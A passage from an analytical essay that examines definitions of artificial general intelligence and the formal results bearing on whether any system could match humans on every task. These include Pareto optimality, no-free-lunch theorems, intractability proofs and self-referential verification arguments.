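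A limit on perplexity would also leave companies free to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. This can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long projects without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable without crossing it.

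## The view that "every task" is the wrong demand

Some researchers reject the demand that a system match humans on every task, however precisely it is stated. One group points out that individual people don't meet it. Another thinks human ability is too narrow a target. A third wants researchers to stop organising their work around AGI.

### General intelligence without a threshold

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, conclude that large language models already have general intelligence. Their argument runs roughly like this:

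1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No individual can do every cognitive task.
3. General intelligence therefore doesn't require doing every cognitive task.
4. People credit each other with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside each other's heads.
5. Current language models perform at least as well as many people who get this credit.
6. By the same standard, these models have general intelligence too.

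The first half of the argument is sound if individual people have general intelligence. The second half is more controversial, because evidence that establishes general intelligence in a person may not establish it in a machine.

Chen and colleagues propose replacing "every task" with evidence that accumulates in three tiers, as Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few people achieve it. In February 2026 they judged that the leading models had reached the first two.

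Many of these items are testable. For example, other researchers at the same university found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time in a Turing test. But Chen and colleagues don't specify how many items a system needs or how many failures would disqualify it. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary" and rely instead on clear cases like humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

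Daniel Story, commenting on the same page, complains that Chen and colleagues shift their standard. He says they start from the idea that an AGI can manage nearly every cognitive task people can, but dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans, even though people use their minds to control their bodies. Chen and colleagues cite Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. His example shows that a person can be brilliant without moving much, but it doesn't settle whether controlling a body counts as a cognitive task.

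Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse them of redefining the term. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that good results on familiar tests don't establish it. Their examples of what models can't do date from early 2026, but their complaint doesn't depend on those examples. They are right that the older accounts stress breadth, but the formal definition they cite, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, sets no threshold, so it can't show that a system falls short of AGI.

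Other critics doubt that behaviour is enough. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers and still not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter would accept such a table as intelligent, so no test of behaviour could settle this disagreement. Vannacci (2026) says in *AI and the human mind* that to establish AGI, a system would have to behave in ways that its known mechanism cannot fully account for. I don't think any computer program could meet that condition, because the program, its inputs and any random numbers it uses always account for what it does.

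One reader quoted in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thinks the bar is too low for a different reason. A language model has far more data, memory and energy than any person, so the reader expects that a person with the same resources would do at least as well. The reader suggests comparing the machine with a human who needs the same energy and space. In the earlier template, this means setting equal budgets, which Chen and colleagues don't require.

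### One human and many humans

It is easy to confuse the claim that no one human can do every task with the claim that nobody can state a standard built from many humans. The first is true. Surgeons, translators and pilots can each do things that most other people can't, and nobody has all of their skills. The second is false, because a standard can use a different person for each task:

For every task t in T: P(A, t, B) ≥ the highest P(h, t, B′) of any human h.

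The earlier table had a row for this standard, with the better of Ann's and Bo's scores on each task. Ann, Bo and the system all fall short of it, but it is still exact. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition combines many people too.

Majumdar objects that there is no agreed way to combine human abilities. That is a reason to state the chosen standard, such as the best person at each task or the median of those with the relevant skill. It doesn't show that choosing a standard is impossible, though it could be impossible to find the best person in the world at each task.

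Chen and colleagues' argument shows that a system could fall short of humanity's combined abilities and still have the kind of general intelligence that one person has, but it doesn't refute the "every task" claim. A system that met the combined standard would do at least as well as every individual on every task, which is closer to what many people call superintelligence. Chen says people in the debate often confuse the two.

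### Human intelligence as a specialised intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the assumption that people have general intelligence. They consider two arguments for it. The first is that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things, including planning, moving around and abstract thinking. But the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that humanity as a whole can produce a specialist in anything. They respond that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess compared with other people but not compared with the best computers. They conclude that evolution made humans good at what mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't see their blind spots.

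Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, makes the same point in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), arguing that if human intelligence were general, a $30 gadget couldn't beat people at chess. But he says there is "no question" that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun in December 2025 that general intelligence differs from universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all.

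This disagreement is largely about whether to count limits on time and memory. With unlimited time and paper, a person could follow any computer program by hand, one step at a time. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that gives a yes or no for every setting of 100 switches has to cover 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰. Most such rules can't be described in much less space than the full list of answers, so nobody could learn one. But no computer could store one either, and hardly anyone would want it to. The argument shows that humans aren't universal, though Hassabis had not claimed they were.

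It also barely weakens the "every task" claim, because a system can match humans on everything humans do whether or not those abilities deserve the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues call several definitions of AGI inconsistent, including Hendrycks's, because the definitions treat human abilities as general. Replacing "general" with "human-level" would remove the inconsistency. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that the wording of a field's ultimate goal matters, because a goal based on humans can lead researchers to imitate people and neglect useful things that people can't do. That is a reasonable objection to the goal, but it doesn't make the "every task" claim false or unclear.

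They also argue that specialists perform better than generalists when resources are limited, so different AIs should handle protein folding and laundry. Yet they accept that a broad system might match a specialist by sending each job to a specialised part of itself. A collection of specialists with a good dispatcher could then count as one system that does every task.

Their replacement for AGI is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. "Any task" is still a universal demand, and "exceed" is stricter than "match". Taken literally, the demand is sometimes impossible to meet. For example, many people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a system could beat them only on something like speed or cost. The paper's abstract avoids some of these cases by limiting the demand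 to anything "important".

The main change is that the system must be able to learn each task well enough to outperform humans after some practice, rather than already being able to do so. It doesn't have to be better at every task at once, so it could forget Hungarian while learning to fly.

Goldfeder and colleagues would measure SAI by how fast a system learns new skills. Testers can measure that speed for one skill once they fix a starting point and a target level, but ranking systems across several skills again depends on how the testers average the results.

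The definition sets no time limit, so a system that hasn't learned a skill yet might still learn it later. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "utility" undefined, although it determines which tasks outside human ability count. With a list of tasks and a deadline for each, a claim of SAI would be testable, and failing to learn even one human task in time would refute it.

### Dropping AGI as a goal

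Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that people disagree about AGI partly because they disagree about which abilities are worth having and what AI is for. They think more evidence about AI systems can't settle this. They compare intelligence to health, another idea that includes a judgement about what is good, and don't offer another definition of AGI.

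Definitions of AGI set very different goals. The philosopher David Chalmers requires AI to be at least as intelligent as an average human. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar require AGI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Steve Wozniak's test is whether a machine can enter an average American home and make a cup of coffee, while Gary Marcus requires success on at least three of five tasks. Two laboratories could therefore both say they are working toward AGI while their goals have very little in common.

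Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. Apart from this false appearance of agreement, the trap most relevant to the "every task" claim is what they call generality debt, in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but nobody can specify those conditions for a system that is supposed to work everywhere. The other traps are vague concepts that encourage bad science, value judgements that pass for technical ones, goals that become popular through luck or money, and the exclusion of communities and other disciplines from setting goals.

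Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the single goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people. A specific goal might be to detect a certain kind of fracture in hospital X-rays at least as often as radiologists do. Researchers can test that and learn from a failure. No number of such results would show whether a system matches humans on every task, but that isn't their purpose. If the field needs one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as hard to define as AGI.

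They consider defining AGI better instead, and admit they can't rule out a definition that avoids the traps. They still prefer to drop the goal because people want AGI to be a single vision for the whole field, and because the term now attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. These are good reasons not to plan research around AGI, but they don't affect whether a theorem about one exact definition is true.

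The people who reject "every task" also disagree with one another. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio, a co-author of the paper on goals, dismissed Chen and colleagues' conclusion as the latest claim that AGI is here "if we squint". Chen and colleagues set aside the view, held by LeCun, that even humans lack general intelligence, because they considered it too disconnected from most discussion of AI.

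### Failure conditions and unclear edges

A common reply to Chen and colleagues, and to anyone else who talks about AGI without setting a threshold, is that nobody can refute a claim with no stated conditions for failure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says, "A definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed." On this view, competent people need some way to tell whether a given system meets the definition. Experiments don't need to be able to disprove the definition itself, since a definition isn't a prediction.

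Without a fixed threshold, people can also change their standard for AGI without noticing. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, said that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He now thinks the ability to learn from experience is still missing.

Defenders can answer that many useful concepts have unclear edges. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities, and *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026) notes that philosophers have analysed intelligence in the same way. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, compares general intelligence to a biological species. Members of a species share many features, which mechanisms such as reproduction keep together. Hybrids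 blur the boundary between some species, but biologists can still distinguish clear cases, such as a sparrow and a salmon.

Reynolds also shows that a concept with unclear edges can come with tests. To measure lasting learning, a tester teaches a system something, checks that the system has learned it, and tests it again one, three and seven days later in new sessions without tools or notes. If the system scores 0.8 at first and then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, it has kept 100%, 75% and 50% of what it learned, for an average of 75%. Other tests check whether a system's strengths and weaknesses stay the same when conditions change, and whether it corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts. A system can do badly on all these tests, though Reynolds sets no firm pass mark.

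His proposed weights for different abilities work less well. He argues that a system that can't store memories lacks something essential, and objects to Hendrycks's equal weights partly for that reason. But his example lowers the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%, so a system with full marks for everything else and zero for storage would score 93% on his scale, compared with 90% on Hendrycks's.

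The comparison with species answers only part of the complaint. A concept with unclear boundaries can still clearly exclude some things, as general intelligence excludes the pocket calculator. But the dispute is about whether language models are clear or borderline cases of general intelligence, and the calculator example doesn't help settle that. Chen and colleagues could make their claim refutable without drawing a single sharp line. For example, they could say in advance that a system qualifies if it matches a typical adult on at least 95% of a published list of tasks, fails if it does so on fewer than 70%, and is borderline in between. Both thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, but a system that scored 60% would clearly fail.

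## Whether any system could match humans on every task

Whether any system could match humans on every task depends mostly on which tasks count. If there is no restriction, a system can match a person on every task only by copying all of that person's choices, including mistakes. If the set of tasks is finite and resources are unlimited, a system can pass by storing a long enough list of answers. The versions of the claim worth debating fall between these extremes.

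### Every computable environment

The widest range considered so far is the set of all computable environments, over which Legg and Hutter average. Leike and Hutter prove a theorem about this range that concerns Pareto optimality, an idea from economics. A policy π is Pareto optimal in a set of environments M if there is no other policy π′ such that

V(π′, e) ≥ V(π, e) for every e in M, and V(π′, e) > V(π, e) for at least one e in M.

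In other words, no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. He called this a natural demand to make of an optimal policy. AIXI maximises a weighted average of rewards in which every environment has some weight. A policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher average, which is impossible because AIXI's average is already the maximum.

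Leike and Hutter later showed that meeting the demand is no achievement, because *every* policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. A program that always presses the same button is as Pareto optimal as AIXI. They argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that π is not Pareto optimal. Then some policy π′ does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.
2. The two policies must act differently somewhere. Take the first step, k, at which they choose different actions after the same history, with future rewards still counting.
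3. Build an environment that plays back the observations and rewards of that history for the first k − 1 steps. If the agent then takes π's action, it gets the maximum reward at every later step. If it takes any other action, it gets nothing from then on.
4. Both policies earn the same amount before step k. After that, π gets everything and π′ gets nothing, so π′ does worse in this environment, which contradicts step 1.

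The new environment is computable, even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. The environment is also very simple, so the theorem also holds for much smaller ranges, as long as they include environments of this kind.

Suppose Ann and a system each choose between two buttons in every round, and a reward in round t counts for 1/2ᵗ of its face value. Both press "left" for three rounds. In the fourth, after seeing the same screens, Ann presses "right" and the system presses "left". One computable environment shows those screens, gives no reward for three rounds, and from the fourth round on gives a reward of 1 per round to anyone whose fourth press was "right". Ann's total in this environment is 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/8, and the system's is 0. In a second environment, which rewards a fourth press of "left" instead, the results are reversed.

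Real people are less consistent than this, but that doesn't help the system. If Ann presses "right" 70% of the time in round four and the system does so 60% of the time, she still averages more in the first environment, 0.0875 to the system's 0.075.

### Why "exceeding" drops out

Suppose a system does at least as well as Ann in every computable environment. Her policy is Pareto optimal, like every other policy, so the system can't do better than her in any of them. It can therefore "always match or exceed" her only by doing exactly as well as she does in every environment.

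The system also has to make the same choices as Ann for as long as rewards count, because if any choice differed, she would do better in some environment. For example, if she would answer 54 when asked for 7 × 8, she would do better than a pocket calculator in an environment that rewards the answer 54.

Matching two people is harder still. If Ann and Bo would ever respond differently to the same history, one environment rewards only her response and another rewards only his. A system that picks one response fails in the environment that rewards the other, and a system that tosses a coin gets, on average, half the later reward in each. No system can therefore match the best human at every task in this range.

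The same argument shows that Ann can't match a thermostat in every computable environment, so it doesn't reveal a special human power. The problem is that the range of environments includes ones that reward arbitrary actions. Someone who asks whether AI can match doctors is not asking about an environment that rewards one particular wrong diagnosis.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

The no-free-lunch theorems reach a similar result by counting. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to some yes-or-no questions and has to predict the answers to ten new ones. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. If all of them are equally likely whatever the learner has seen, every method gets five right on average. This holds for Ann and for a careful statistician, as well as for tossing a coin or betting against every pattern in the data.

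Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that two agents that act differently each beat the other somewhere, but it doesn't show how often or by how much. In the no-free-lunch setting, the wins and losses cancel exactly, so a learner that beats Ann on some sets of answers must lose to her on others.

Majumdar correctly concludes that no notion of "general learning" is independent of the task distribution, but the result assumes that every set of answers is equally likely, which is a very strong assumption. It implies that the past carries no information about the future, so someone who has seen the sun rise ten thousand times should still give tomorrow's sunrise a 50% chance. Few people believe the world is like that. Legg and Hutter's weights instead favour simple environments, and under those weights a learner that looks for simple patterns does better on average than one that bets against those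 patterns.

The theorems also have limits within mathematics. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists no-free-lunch results for learning from examples and for optimisation (searching for the best solution to a problem), but also "free lunch" results for some continuous and coevolutionary problems. The result for learning concerns answers that the learner has to guess. It doesn't apply to adding two numbers or checking a proof, where a program can work out the answer from the question alone.

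### Solving everything and solving what people solve

Some definitions of AGI require a system that can solve any problem, without mentioning people. Majumdar calls this kind of definition "either mathematically impossible or conceptually empty". He objects that a broad enough range of problems includes the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. If someone narrows the range until success is possible, he argues, the definition's meaning comes entirely from the restriction.

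The first half of the objection is correct, and it rules out requiring a system to solve everything. The second half is overstated. A chess player can still learn something from a claim about a restricted range, such as "It solves every problem in this chess book."

A problem's undecidability does not by itself prevent a system from solving every instance people can solve, because people can't solve every instance either. For example, a program with no loops that never calls itself or another program always halts, and a simple checker can recognise such programs. If these were the only halting programs people could identify as halting, the checker would match people on all of them.

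Arguing from undecidability to a human advantage requires a further premise, that human reasoning goes beyond what any algorithm can do. The physicist Roger Penrose has defended a premise of this kind using Gödel's theorems. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that Penrose may still accept that thinking is computational in some sense, but not a process that a Turing machine could carry out. If Penrose is wrong and a computer could simulate a person's reasoning step by step, the simulation would solve every instance that the person solves, including instances of undecidable problems. Panigrahy and Sharan make assumptions about the system instead, so they don't need Penrose's premise.

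### A table that passes the test

If the range is finite, however, the demand can become too easy to satisfy. A table of the best human answers would match people on any finite list of instances, just as a table could answer any finite list of halting questions.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some fixed length, such as an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and gives the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, yet Block argued that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. But most people who use the "every task" claim state it only in terms of performance, and by that standard the machine would match people.

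Nobody could build it, because there are too many possible strings of text. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are 30⁵⁵, or about 10⁸¹, strings of 55 characters, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Leaving out the nonsense would still leave too many. If sensible English carries about one bit of information per character, there are around 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, sensible conversations of 1,000 characters.

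In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson points out that such tables exist for conversations of any fixed length, so it is impossible to prove that no program could pass a test of that length. A sceptic who judges only by behaviour has to show instead that any program that passed would need far too much time or memory as conversations got longer. The table itself needs too much memory, because each extra character multiplies the number of conversations it has to store.

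Leike and Hutter apply the same method to universal intelligence. Their version of the score gives later rewards less weight, so a table that copies an agent's first k moves scores almost as well as the agent. If each step counts half as much as the one before, a table that copies ten steps scores within 1/1,024 of the original agent, even if that agent is the uncomputable AIXI. The table needs 1,023 entries if there are two possible observations per step, and about 10¹⁸ if there are 100.

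When the range is finite, the claim that some program matches people on every instance is therefore informative mainly because of its budget. Without a budget, the claim can be true of almost any finite list. If the program must also fit on one computer and answer within an hour, the claim may well be false, and it would be worth knowing if it were true.

### Whether a system could learn to match people

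A small, fast program that behaves like a person might exist and still be impossible to find. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources required become infeasibly large as the situations it must handle become more complex.

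They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of how people behave and can use any learning method, present or future. Each record pairs a situation s with a human behaviour b. Her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is this:

- **Given:** a size limit K and a way to draw samples from a distribution D.
- **Task:** find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

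Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), for a situation s drawn from D.

Here n is the length of a situation in bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random looks human. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be small, but they can't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

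This is a very low bar. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice looks human 25% of the time. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², the program has to look human only 25.01% of the time.

The standard also differs from "match or exceed" because it measures how closely a system resembles humans rather than how well it performs. If everyone gets a sum wrong in the same way, a program that answers correctly fails the standard in that case. Even a flawless proof would therefore leave open whether someone could train a system to do human tasks well in its own way.

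The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to decide from samples (x, y) whether an efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. Here x is a string of n bits, y is a single bit, and one of the two cases is guaranteed to be true. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that this problem is intractable.

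Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. Anyone could feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and then test the resulting program on fresh samples. The method should find a program that beats chance if a perfect predictor exists, and no such program exists otherwise. On 10,000 fresh samples, a coin flip would get about 5,000 right, give or take about 50, while a program with 55% accuracy would get about 5,500. A few repetitions would make the answer clear. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so the fast method can't exist. Arguments of this type also assume that certain hard problems have no fast solutions, which Guerzhoy describes as widely believed but unproven.

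van Rooij and colleagues draw sweeping conclusions. They write that any AI built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that current systems are "decoys" whose likeness to people disappears under rigorous testing. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make the pieces and combine them would be a fast way to make the whole.

### The reply about the data

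Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof changes the meaning of D. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr. Ingenia's problem, but in the proof it is whatever distribution comes with the Perfect-vs-Chance problem. The learning method therefore has to work on every distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on those other distributions, and then there would be no contradiction.

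The order of the quantifiers matters here, as it did with the halting problem. Compare these two claims:

- No fast method succeeds on every distribution.
- No fast method succeeds on the distribution of human behaviour.

The proof supports the first claim, which Guerzhoy says was already well known in outline, but the conclusions about AGI depend on the second. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe Perfect-vs-Chance as a somewhat unnatural problem with "no special connection to human cognition".

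Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to show that the proof is flawed. Because the proof uses no facts about people, it would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do this more than a decade ago. The same kind of substitution would imply that no method can learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

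van Rooij and colleagues defend their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, since Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and every other advantage. Guerzhoy answers that they made her problem easier in some ways but may have made it harder in another, by asking her to cope with arbitrary distributions. This objection is decisive against the proof as it stands. A lower bound needs every change to make the problem easier, or at least no harder.

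A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard cases. With pen and paper, people can in principle follow any algorithm. For example, someone could encrypt messages by hand, and an observer who saw only the original and encrypted messages might never learn to predict the results. Guerzhoy replies that the learning problem may become easy if the data include the person's written working, and that if the data leave out a secret key, failure is certain but not very interesting. He also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, rather than known ones whose code a system could find in its training data.

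Another obstacle to repairing the proof is that every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure that suits images. Some other bias might suit human behaviour, and the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule this out, because they concern averages over all possible patterns. Ruling it out would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy claims only that the proof leaves open whether learning human behaviour is tractable.

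Existing systems are also evidence against the wider conclusions. Van Rooij and colleagues say that AI systems fail to meet even their low standard. Yet language models predict the next word of human-written text far better than chance, and writing is a large part of human behaviour. This success at today's scale doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex. But for the same reason, the theorem can't show that a particular system, now or in twenty years, must fail.

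Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original paper. In his 2026 paper on scepticism about language models, he repeats the criticism and adds an argument from evolution against claims of intractability in general. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing such creatures is intractable, either an astronomically unlikely event occurred or the standard assumptions about hard problems are wrong. This argument is weaker than his point about the data, because evolution did not work by learning from samples of human behaviour, and a single success is little evidence of how the required resources grow with complexity.

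### Task ranges that avoid both problems

Four restrictions on the range, or on the budget, deal with the obstacles described above:

| Obstacle | Restriction |
| --- | --- |
| Some environment rewards any action a person happens to take | Fix what counts as success in advance, by a rule that doesn't depend on who is acting |
| No algorithm solves every instance | Count only instances that people can solve within a stated budget |
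| A table of stored answers passes | Limit the system's memory and time, and include far more instances than it could store |
| Past answers carry no information about new ones | Include only tasks whose instructions or examples help with new instances |

Multiplying two 20-digit numbers satisfies all four. Arithmetic determines the right answer, whatever Ann would write. A patient person can do it on paper with 400 single-digit multiplications and some addition. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ possible pairs, too many to store, but the method people learn at school works for all of them. A short program using that method multiplies any pair correctly in a fraction of a second, so it matches or exceeds every human on every instance, and a programmer can prove that it does. For this task, the "every" demand is meaningful and can be met.

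The first restriction allows the program to exceed people as well as match them. In the unrestricted range, each of Ann's slips earns a reward in some environment. When success means getting the arithmetic right, her slips only lower her score. The restriction also excludes tasks such as "say what Ann would say", which she wins by definition.

When an agent has to learn a task by trial and error, a single early mistake can be permanent. Hutter studied a class of environments, called ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always find its way back to any state, and what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. He proved that a single policy can, in the long run, earn as much reward per step as the best possible policy for each environment in the class. For example, if an agent wastes its first 1,000 steps learning how things work and then acts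 perfectly, the wasted steps lower its average reward over a million steps by at most 0.1% of the maximum. No human could outperform such a policy in the long run in any of these environments.

Much human work isn't like that. A surgeon can't undo a fatal error, and a pilot can't learn to land by crashing. A definition that covers such work has to state what the system may learn or practise beforehand, just as surgeons and pilots train before they operate on patients or fly passengers. The long run may also be longer than anyone can wait, and Hutter's result sets no limit on computation.

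Program verification can also satisfy the four restrictions if the range contains only programs that people can verify within a stated time. But that range may include programs that contain a copy of the system under test.

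## Whether an accurate and trusted system can match human reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. Their short proof builds a program that runs a copy of the system to get a verdict on the program itself, then does the opposite. What this result shows about people and machines depends heavily on how "trusted" is defined.

### Accuracy and trust

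A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct, no matter how often it abstains. If the system makes random choices, every answer it could give must be correct, so one wrong answer in a billion runs makes it inaccurate. Panigrahy and Sharan chose this strict standard because even a small chance of error may be unacceptable in critical work, where a confident mistake can do far more harm than an abstention.

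The main task is program verification, which here means deciding whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning it halts on every input. An accurate system never passes a program that runs forever on some input, and never rejects a well-behaved one.

A set of people trusts a system if everyone in the set assumes that it is accurate. The set may contain only one person, and the assumption may rest on a mathematical proof, years of testing or both. A system can be accurate but not trusted, for instance if nobody has found a way to show that it makes no mistakes. People can also trust an inaccurate system if it has passed every test so far but still contains a bug.

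According to the theorem, if a system is accurate and at least one person trusts it, there is an instance that a person can prove and the system has no chance of solving. The system is therefore not human-level in the sense defined earlier. A system can still have any two of the three properties. One that always abstains is accurate, and people can safely trust it. A coin flip is human-level on a literal reading of the definition, and someone could mistakenly trust it. A proof searcher can be accurate and human-level if human proofs stay within its theory and nobody assumes that it is accurate.

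### A program that does the opposite

In the simplest case, the system A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. The program, G, takes no input and works like this:

1. It runs A on the text of G.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", G loops for ever.
3. If A gives any other answer, G stops.

Programmers have a standard technique for giving a program access to its own text, so the first step is allowed. A has three possible answers:

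| A's answer about G | What G then does | Result for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Well-behaved" | Loops for ever | A false answer |
| "Not well-behaved" | Stops | A false answer |
| "Don't know" | Stops | No false answer, but G is unsolved |

An accurate A can't answer "well-behaved", because that would be false. It therefore has to abstain, so G reaches the third step and stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this without running anything.

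Unlike the perfect checker in Turing's proof, A is allowed to abstain, so an accurate A can exist. It just can't solve this instance.

In this simple case, a person can prove that G halts without trusting A. Since A always finishes, they can run G and see it stop, and a record of the run is a proof that G halts. That record might be billions of steps long, whereas the proof that relies on trust takes two sentences. Trust is essential only when running the program can't settle the question.

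### Systems that never finish or answer at random

The simple proof fails if A might run forever, because G could then wait forever for A's answer, and someone who trusts A couldn't tell whether G halts. The proof also doesn't cover a randomized A, which might abstain in one run and answer "well-behaved" in the next.

Panigrahy and Sharan solve both problems by having the program check a trace instead of running A. A trace is a complete record of one run of A, step by step. Their second program, called R here, takes two inputs, a program P and a supposed trace T:

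1. R checks whether T is a possible trace of A examining P. If not, R stops.
2. R checks whether T ends with the answer that P is well-behaved. If not, R stops.
3. Otherwise, R runs P with the pair (P, T) as its input, and returns P's output with the word "Not" in front.

For example, suppose P prints "Yes" for every input, and T records a run in which A correctly passes P. R then returns "Not Yes". If T is instead a shopping list, R stops at the first step.

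If A is accurate, R halts on every input. Its first two steps only read a finite record. R reaches the third step only if A has passed P as well-behaved, and an accurate A passes only programs that halt on every input, including this one.

But A can never answer that R is well-behaved. Suppose it did so in some run with trace T. When R is given the pair (R, T), it goes on to the third step, because the trace is genuine and ends with the right words. There it runs itself on the same pair and returns its own output with "Not" in front. If the output is "Yes", for example, it must also be "Not Yes". No finite text can equal itself with an extra word added, so no such trace exists.

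The argument also holds if A makes random choices. If A had any chance of answering "well-behaved", at least one trace would end with that answer. A therefore can't ever give the right answer, no matter how many times it runs. The argument applies to a language model too, as long as the model is a definite program that R can refer to.

Panigrahy and Sharan state unconditionally that A can never call R well-behaved, but this step also requires A to be accurate. If A could make mistakes, R might keep calling itself forever and never produce an output. A's answer would then be wrong, but there would be no contradiction. The theorem already assumes that A is accurate, so the omission doesn't affect the result.

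R has infinitely many possible inputs, so no number of test runs can show that it halts on all of them. Here the person's proof does depend on trusting A.

### Planning, networks and harmful programs

For planning, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that queries A on whether the program itself will halt on one particular input. The program stops if A outputs "does not halt", and otherwise loops for ever. An accurate A can't output that, because it would be false, so the program never halts. To turn this into a planning problem, they treat each state of the program as a position, each step of the computation as a move, and halting as the goal. A person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that no sequence of moves reaches the goal, but A can't solve the instance. This proof covers deterministic systems. A version in the appendix, in which the goal is reachable, also covers randomised systems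 that always finish.

This is a halting problem written as a planning problem, so it shows little about how well a system could schedule flights or plan deliveries.

The result about networks adds a time limit, T. The program calls A to check whether the program itself will halt within T steps. If A outputs "does not halt in time", the program stops. Otherwise it loops forever.

Suppose the limit T is a million steps, and the program needs 20 steps besides those A uses. If A answers "does not halt in time" after 500,000 steps, the program stops after 500,020, which is within the limit, so A's answer is false. In general, if the program needs c extra steps, an accurate A has to abstain whenever it runs for less than about T − c steps, which is 999,980 here. Someone who trusts A can prove the right answer in a few lines, and raising the limit to a trillion steps lengthens the proof only by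 the extra digits of T.

A can't use the person's reasoning to answer quickly. If it answered after 500 steps, the program would stop and the answer would be false. The person can answer quickly because the program doesn't depend on what the person says.

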